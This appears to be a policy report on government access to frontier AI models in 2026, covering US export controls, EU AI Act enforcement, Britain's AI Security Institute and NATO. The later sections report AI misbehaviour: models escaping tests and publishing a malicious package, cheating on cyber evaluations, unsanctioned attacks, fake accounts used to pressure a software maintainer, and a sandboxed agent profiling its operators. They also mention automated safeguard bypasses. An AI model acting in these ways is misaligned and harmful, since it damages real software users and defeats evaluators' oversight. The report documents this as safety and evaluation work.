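Kessler told the committee that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law.

This is an argument for pausing Fable 5, but a much weaker one for taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so they gained nothing from a way around Fable's. Lutnick came close to accepting this distinction on 26 June, when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

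A user's nationality also has little to do with a faulty safeguard. As written, the order would have denied Fable 5 to British police but not to American criminals. Commerce probably chose a nationality rule because export law let it restrict foreigners but not halt sales to Americans. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown, which the government had not ordered, addressed the stated danger better than the order did.

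As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

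Allied governments were not party to this arrangement, but a dispute over it could end their access. Kessler made the wider threat explicit when he told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme the president announced in June.

### The November rule on AI chips

Five months later Commerce regulated remote use again, this time with a published rule about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other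 places under a US arms embargo.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power, across one data centre or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks run.

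| | June letter | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Two AI models, including access to them | Advanced chips for certain data centres |
| Who counts as foreign or risky | Every foreign person | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in embargoed countries or Macau |
| Minimum amount of use | None | 12 million units of processing performance |
| Form | Private letter to one company | Published rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
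| Time to comply | None | 90 days for existing services |

The chip rule has a stronger legal basis. The licence applies to the chips themselves, which cross a border or are put to a different use, so Commerce did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. A court could not infer from this that the June letter was unlawful, but the rule shows that Commerce can restrict remote use without having to know each user's nationality.

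The rule is also easier on most allies. A Chinese citizen at a British bank does not trigger it, although a large British customer with a Chinese parent company would. SK Telecom, whose parent is Korean, would not count as Chinese under this test. But the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Thailand is a US treaty ally. American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

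Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Japan may therefore have been shrewd to take its request for Mythos to the Treasury in May.

The rule also deleted the unenforced list entry for model weights. Commerce could write a new entry, but until it does, its quickest way to control a model will again be to send the developer a private letter.

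## The European Union seeks access for its cybersecurity agency

The June order interrupted the European Union's negotiations with Anthropic over access to Claude Mythos. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had been asking for the model since April. At the end of May the company offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA apparently did not start testing a model until about September. Unlike most of the other allies that wanted access, the EU also had a law that would soon let it inspect and fine the company.

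### From the first meetings to an offer

By 11 May the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic but still had no access to its Mythos model, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were also demanding access. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, and that no European institution could see the findings. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

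OpenAI offered Europe GPT-5.5-Cyber at the same time. Quartz (2026) reports that the intended users included businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Schaefer adds that OpenAI's engineers were to give security briefings. Although OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in looking more generous than its rival, it was offering a restricted model to an office that would soon be able to fine it.

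Anthropic had less freedom to make such an offer because Washington opposed wider access to Mythos. When Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a final decision would probably need further approval. No published US rule then required Anthropic to ask permission, but the company was unlikely to give an EU agency access against the White House's wishes.

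That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one unsettled question was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems. This mattered to ENISA because it runs the EU's vulnerability database, and its prompts could expose sensitive information about European software.

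### Did ENISA use Mythos before September?

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that the order had cut ENISA off, while the industrial security firm Dragos and the network supplier Cisco kept Mythos Preview. But ENISA had no working access at the start of June, and no published account shows it logging in before the order on 12 June. It seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using. Because the order did not name Mythos Preview, ENISA might have kept access to that version if it had already been using it.

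ENISA still had to wait for access after the order was lifted. Talks over the nature and scope of that access took months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

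ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has. The configuration affects the test results, because a model whose safeguards block much of the work will look weaker than it is.

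The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. An agency in a hurry could make the same configuration mistake, so some of the time spent on secure arrangements was probably worthwhile.

Neither side appears to have announced a change in ENISA's access since September. If ENISA counts as an existing Glasswing member, Anthropic's October rules move it to Specialized Access, where the US government helps vet every user.

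### What the AI Act lets Brussels demand

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (ITM, 2025), but Mythos is too new to qualify for this extension. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for instance by helping attackers.

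The Commission can go through five stages with a developer of such a model:

1. **Talk.** The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions about compliance, which it has held since 2025.
2. **Ask for documents and information.**
3. **Test the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the AI Office may do this to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access over a network or by other technical means, including to source code. The request has to give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.
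4. **Order changes.** The Commission can require measures that reduce the risk. In serious cases, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Impose a fine** of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The unit responsible for all this had 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web.

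According to the European Commission, the rules apply to developers based anywhere, but only if they place the model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still being used for research before release. In April, when Anthropic had named no European member of Glasswing, it could have argued that Mythos Preview was not on the EU market. European inspectors may therefore be unable to examine a model that a company withholds from Europe completely.

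By August, Anthropic could not make that argument as easily. Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, had reportedly joined Glasswing in June, and Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, had been on sale worldwide since July.

The Act also excludes AI systems that public bodies or private companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer supplied a system only to a defence ministry, the AI Office could not use the Act to police it. But an army's use of a model does not exempt that model when a bank buys it. Because the exclusion refers to systems, a general-purpose model inside an excluded system may still fall under the Act if the developer also sells the model to civilians. The exclusion does not affect ENISA's own access, because the agency's work is civilian.

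### Regulators and defenders need different terms

Anthropic gave ENISA the model under a voluntary arrangement. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and the Commission holds the power to demand access. The Next Web's description of ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create is therefore misleading.

The Commission distinguishes the two kinds of testing in the footnotes to its July action plan. A regulator assesses the risks a model creates and whether the developer's safeguards reduce them. A defender tests how well the model performs a particular security job, such as sorting real flaws from false alarms. The access terms each needs depend on the testing it does.

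| | AI Office as regulator | ENISA or a power company as defender |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The AI Act | An agreement with the developer |
| Most useful version | The model with and without its safeguards | The least restricted version its staff can use safely |
| How long it needs access | For each evaluation | For as long as it has software to protect |
| Secrets most at risk | The developer's | The defender's |
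| What it does with a finding | Orders changes or imposes a fine | Repairs the flaw or warns others |

A defender that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about the developer's faults. If ENISA found a serious way around Mythos 5's safeguards, telling the AI Office could protect the public, but it could also lead to a fine for Anthropic and make the company less willing to give ENISA the next version. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it may hope that a generous offer to ENISA will make the AI Office more lenient.

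The Commission negotiates access for ENISA, while its AI Office regulates Anthropic. In May Regnier connected the two roles by saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Office could lawfully use those powers to test Mythos, but not to have Mythos scan a hospital's software, because such a scan has nothing to do with Anthropic's compliance or the risks of its model.

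The Commission could reduce the conflict by keeping the officials who negotiate access out of decisions on fines. ENISA's agreement should let it report a dangerous fault to the AI Office without losing access to the model.

### When US law forbids what EU law demands

The US licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, 33 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. If the two had overlapped, Anthropic could have faced contradictory orders.

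Suppose Commerce again requires a licence for foreign access to a Mythos model, while the safeguarded Fable version stays on sale in Europe. Assume also that hosted access counts as an export, which no court has decided. The AI Office sends a formal request, with a deadline, to test the Mythos version because it is roughly what an attacker would have after getting past Fable's safeguards. Neither government's order cancels the other, and each side has several ways to respond.

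| Who acts | Option | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Give access without a licence | Possible criminal charges in the United States |
| Developer | Refuse | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Developer | Apply for a licence and ask Brussels to wait | Delay, and Washington may still refuse |
| Developer | Withdraw Fable from Europe | Lost sales, and European customers lose the model |
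| Brussels | Accept documents and other people's test results | The AI Office cannot check the results itself |
| Brussels | Appoint American experts to test the model in the United States | Some of their findings may need a licence too |
| Brussels | Fine the developer | A dispute with Washington, and still no access |
| Brussels | Order Fable off the market | European defenders lose it as well |
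| Washington | License a small, named AI Office team | Some risk of leakage, and other regulators will ask for the same |
| Washington | Refuse a licence | An American company may pay the fine, and allies have another reason to buy elsewhere |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Its executives would probably still be more afraid of breaking US export law, since they could face criminal charges. The Commission also has discretion over fines and must keep them proportionate. A developer that applied for a licence immediately and handed over everything else would have a strong case for a small fine or none.

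The Commission might be able to get the model assessed fairly quickly by using American experts. The AI Act allows it to appoint outside experts, and under the June letter Anthropic needed no licence to give US citizens inside the United States access to the model. These experts could report how often the safeguards failed without sending Brussels the exploits. But the AI Office would then depend on Americans to assess an American model, which would be hard to defend in the European Parliament.

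A licence for perhaps ten named European officials, working on the developer's own servers, would be better for everyone. Washington would know who had access and could end it within minutes. The AI Office would get its evidence first-hand, and Fable could stay on sale. But the licence is useful only if Washington agrees to it before a dispute, because a government that has just declared a model too dangerous for foreigners will not want to make exceptions.

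### Does regulation put developers off?

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have been reluctant in the spring because it wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little "bureaucratic drag". Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record. The AI Act could make developers still more cautious, because anything they show the AI Office may become evidence against them.

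The timing fits this explanation poorly. Japan and Australia have no law like the AI Act, but they also waited until June. OpenAI offered its model to the AI Office itself in May, less than three months before enforcement was due to begin. White House opposition explains the spring delay better. Regulation may have contributed to the longer wait over the summer, but the disagreements that became public were about security and Anthropic's access to EU systems.

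Others see the same powers as leverage. The Commission threatened in May to use them, they took effect in August, and ENISA had Mythos 5 within six weeks. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, before the powers took effect, and the US order explains part of the delay. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked.

The EU has some leverage, because a company that wants to sell in Europe for years has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its regulator. That leverage is strongest when the AI Office wants documents or an evaluation, and much weaker when a Belgian grid operator wants to use a model to scan its own code, because the AI Act doesn't oblige a developer to accept a customer.

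### The July action plan

On 7 July the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in response to the access problem. The Commission complained that developers chose who got restricted models by criteria they often did not publish, and that they often made these decisions outside Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access.

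The main measure on access is a "European Blueprint", which the Commission is writing with ENISA. It should give developers criteria for judging different kinds of applicant, including EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers. It should also set security conditions to prevent leaks from new users, and create a mechanism for referring eligible organisations to developers. The Commission wants developers to tell it early about planned access programmes. All of this is guidance that developers may ignore.

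| Measure | Due | Money named |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for access | Last quarter of 2026 | None |
| Secure platform for testing AI on cybersecurity tasks | Last quarter of 2026 | None; participants pay their own costs |
| European centre of expertise for evaluating models | 2027 | None |
| Research and development on AI for cybersecurity | By the end of the current EU budget, in 2027 | €200 million |
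| Investment in defence technology companies, including some in AI and cybersecurity | By the end of 2026 | €100 million |

The testing platform will let a power company try a model on a simulated copy of its network, where a mistake cannot cause a blackout. But participants have to bring their own access keys, so a company that Anthropic has turned down will not be able to test Mythos there. The plan raises the possibility of joint purchasing, in which the EU and its member states would buy access together. This could help small countries, whose individual contracts matter little to a developer.

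Neither of the two sums in the plan is set aside for buying access. The €200 million is for research already under way or planned, and only part of the €100 million will go to AI and cybersecurity companies. The Commission estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier models. Even if the total were only €200 billion, the two sums together would cover 0.15% of it.

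The Blueprint is also supposed to set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. A useful plan would name a replacement and have operators practise switching to it. France's Mistral is the obvious European candidate. In May it was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks, according to Semafor. Schaefer describes European developers such as Mistral as far behind the American ones, so a Mistral model would probably find fewer serious flaws. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published the Blueprint, which was due by the end of the month.

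## Britain's AI Security Institute loses and regains early access

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos while the European Commission was still asking for it. AISI, part of the British government since 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. But developers let AISI test their models voluntarily, and in September the White House asked two developers to hold back their new models.

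### What a tester receives

AISI has separate arrangements with each company. Its website lists voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. AISI's April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. Later in 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

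A pre-release test usually begins when the developer gives AISI hosted access to a nearly finished model over a secure connection. For some cyber tests, the developer also switches off the safeguards so that AISI can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

AISI then tests the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it off the real internet. The tasks range from short puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model has to break into. In April, AISI let several models use up to 100 million tokens on one range. It later found that higher token limits change both how difficult a task models can solve and how fast they appear to be progressing. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so staff also have to check how a model succeeded.

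AISI normally gives its findings to the developer first and may publish some of them later. It cannot block a release. The developer gets a serious attack on its safeguards, and would much rather learn of weaknesses from AISI than from a criminal. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated method of producing universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

Other allies get AISI's published results, its free testing software and some of its expertise. AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice, and Britain issued a joint statement with Germany in June. AISI found that, on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months earlier through most of 2025. A government that wants an open-weight model as a fallback can use that finding to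 judge how much ability it would give up.

AISI uses its access to test models and report on them. The British government also had Mythos Preview for defensive work, as a member of Project Glasswing, so Britain could lose early access for testing without losing the models its defenders already used. Testing and defence overlap slightly. In July, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform.

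### How AISI lost access

The June export order made no exception for British testers. Britain asked for one, but Commerce does not appear to have granted it before lifting the controls on 30 June. Moving the tests to AISI's office in San Francisco would not have solved the problem, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been able to test before release.

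Much of what followed comes from anonymous officials, so it helps to set out who said what.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes only to "a set of U.S. organizations" | Anthropic, on the record |
| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around its release | Press |
| By 9 September | Anthropic has not given AISI Mythos 5.1 | Financial Times; AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
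| 24 September | The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until a US review | Politico, citing a senior US official and another source |
| 25 September | Politico's report is correct | An unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The White House has reversed the request | The Telegraph |
| 1 December | AISI has tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, on the record |

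The on-the-record statements contain little detail. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible, but did not mention AISI. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters when Politico's story came out (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). Still, US and UK officials confirmed the story, and neither government seems to have denied it.

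Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The British and American testing institutes had agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but the agreement was little use to AISI when another part of the US government wanted the models held back.

It is less certain that this request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, which suggests a connection, but the date of the request is not public. Anthropic may instead have been acting on an earlier understanding with Washington, as it had promised in June to work with officials on future releases.

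The senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it, or OpenAI may not have received the same request. Or the official may have described the policy as settled when the White House was still working it out. I think this last explanation is the most likely, given how soon the policy changed.

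The official's reason was that US systems should be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for Mythos 5.1, which only approved users could have, but much less for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test these models either. They had already been out for two days when Politico published its story. Keeping them from AISI could protect US systems only if AISI would have received a less guarded version than everyone else.

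AISI could still study models it already had. On 28 September it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But AISI had lost the chance to find such behaviour in time for the developer to fix it before release.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI their models before release without getting into trouble with the administration. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic to comment but got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the White House was becoming more interested in oversight generally.

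The reported change allows developers to share models with AISI but doesn't require them to, and no published document would stop the White House from reversing its position again. AISI's December test is better evidence than the newspaper report that access had resumed, at least with OpenAI, because the institute had OpenAI's newest model with the cyber safeguards off. The test doesn't show whether AISI received that model before the public did.

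### The American review system

The September request grew out of a review system that the Trump administration had been building since June, when Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government testing of frontier models up to 30 days before release. A framework for applying the order followed in August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

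The White House was able to control the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. At the administration's request, OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a few approved American organisations. Two anonymous sources told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's July report.

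These accounts can be reconciled, because officials can object to names on a list of users, or ask a company to wait, without ever formally approving a release. A company can refuse, but the June order had shown how damaging a dispute with the administration could be. Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. That seems right to me for the largest developers, although a company could still argue in court that no published rule required it to apply for anything.

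For allies, the most important open question on Conner's list is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner was still asking it on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. The official who spoke to Politico said the United States tests a model first and partners receive it later. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 fits that account, as does the fact that ENISA did not have the model in September.

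Allies are much better off waiting for access than being banned, but they cannot see the rules that govern the wait. The reported October change concerned Britain, and it is not publicly known whether the Australian or Japanese government could expect the same treatment. There is also no published limit on how long a partner must wait once the American testers have finished.

### The December test

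On 1 December, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI gave this network stronger defences than the test range Mythos Preview had finished in April, and did not build in a route through them.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range's design, drawing on the technical report. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build its network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The network has three separate user-account systems, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software monitors the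 machines for signs of attack.

Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without a network account. AISI told the model to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. It did not tell the model how to do this. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

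| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would complete all twelve only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably higher.

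AISI had misconfigured a router on the range, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the outside. The result therefore doesn't establish that either model could have completed the whole attack AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the mistake did not make the task easy, and the comparison between old and new models still holds.

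Other conditions also favoured the attackers. The network had no human or AI defenders to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. Unlike most companies' networks, it had no cloud services. But it also lacked the real users and old, forgotten systems that usually give attackers extra openings. AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget, better tools around them or a human guide.

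OpenAI's public versions have safeguards that AISI's versions did not, so an ordinary customer could not simply spend $168 and repeat the attack. Someone who stole a copy without safeguards might be able to repeat it, as might a state that trained a comparable model.

### What the British test added

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, using a set of challenges on real software and hardware called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than in AISI's test, where success rose from 0% with the older model to 100% with the newer one.

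One possible explanation is that an attack on a whole network has many steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. In a 20-step attack with no second chances, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of its attempts. At 99%, it will finish about 82%. Real models can go back and try again, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why tests of separate skills may give little warning of a sudden change in a model's ability to complete a whole attack. Building a defended network for such tests is slow and expensive, and a public institute with no model to sell is a good candidate to pay for it.

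Britain could also turn the result into advice quickly. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their resilience. The agency had helped review the network, so it knew which defences the models had beaten. A British hospital would probably pay more attention to that warning than to a score in an American developer's launch announcement.

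AISI published its result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, too late for the published result to influence the release, however good the test was. AISI may have told OpenAI or British officials something earlier, but the public got no advance warning about that model.

### Would American testers be enough?

There is a reasonable case for doing all pre-release testing in the United States. Each outside institute that can use a model without its safeguards is another place where someone might steal access, and RUSI's matrix lists stolen credentials as a risk for almost every kind of access. American testers can work directly with the agencies that have to repair US systems. They share a legal system with the developers, so a dispute over what a tester may keep or publish need not become a diplomatic one.

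One of AISI's own cyber tests provided the best argument for caution. During the test, in July, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said the incident was serious but had caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

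AISI had received a smaller warning in April, when an AI agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. All three would interest a hostile intelligence service. AISI has since strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after the July incident. No published account connects the two, but American officials would have had good reason to ask whether AISI's test environment was secure.

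Moving the tests to America would not have removed the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other providers, so an American institute with an insecure sandbox would face the same problem. Any tester, allied or American, that cannot contain a model should lose access until it can. Wanting to repair US systems first is a reason for a short delay, but a poor reason to exclude AISI completely, especially since British and American hospitals run much of the same software.

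A second institute is also useful when the first is under political pressure. In June, according to Anthropic, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that its parent, the Commerce Department, had treated as faulty. Foreign governments could not tell who was right unless they trusted one of the parties or had tested the models themselves. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them, but it does not answer to the Commerce Department.

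The two governments could address most of the American concerns by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024. If AISI had to wait while Washington used all 30 days before a release, it could start only on the day the public got the model, unless the developer postponed the launch. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra at the median speed would take about three weeks one after another, but under two days if they ran at the same time. Reading the records would take longer, but two institutes working in parallel could finish within the month. They could also agree to keep any dangerous findings private until both countries had repaired their systems.

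## NATO: where the model runs and whose law reaches it

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the US Commerce Department lifted its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. NATO had joined Project Glasswing in June, so the ban had applied to its non-American staff. The leaders said almost nothing about the ban in public.

An official told Politico to expect only brief mentions of AI and cybersecurity in the summit's closing statement, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, though this assumed Washington would let them.

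NATO leaders gave the subject one sentence in *The Ankara Summit Declaration*: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." A warfighting cloud is shared computing on which the forces of several countries can store, exchange and analyse data. AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* reports that an adviser at the US mission to NATO described the goal as an alliance-wide system by 2030. The leaders did not name a supplier, choose a place for the servers or promise any ally a model. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, judges that the European allies' main unspoken aim was to avoid a public argument with the United States, and that they succeeded.

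### What NATO has already bought

NATO's most important AI system, the Maven Smart System, comes from the US data-analysis company Palantir. NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months, making it one of the quickest in NATO's history, and Maven was already in use in nine member countries, according to Janes.

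Maven combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield, which officers use to plan operations and choose targets. NATO has long lacked such a picture. Tom Goffus, its assistant secretary general for operations, complained in Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) that members had enough sensors to track many air threats but kept the data in systems that could not share it with each other.

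Staff had connected 15 systems to Maven by the time Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme at NATO's military headquarters, spoke at a conference in 2026. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports David as saying that Palantir's engineers supply the software and military staff build their own applications on it, just under 50 so far. He also said Maven could restrict each user to the data that user needed to know.

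Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, ten days after the Commerce Department's order, and NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes Maven as able to work with any AI model and names France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples. Both developers have published the weights of many of their models, so NATO could hold its own copies. But neither makes anything comparable to Claude Mythos for cyber work, and although NATO could run a frontier model on Maven, the platform does not give it the right to have one.

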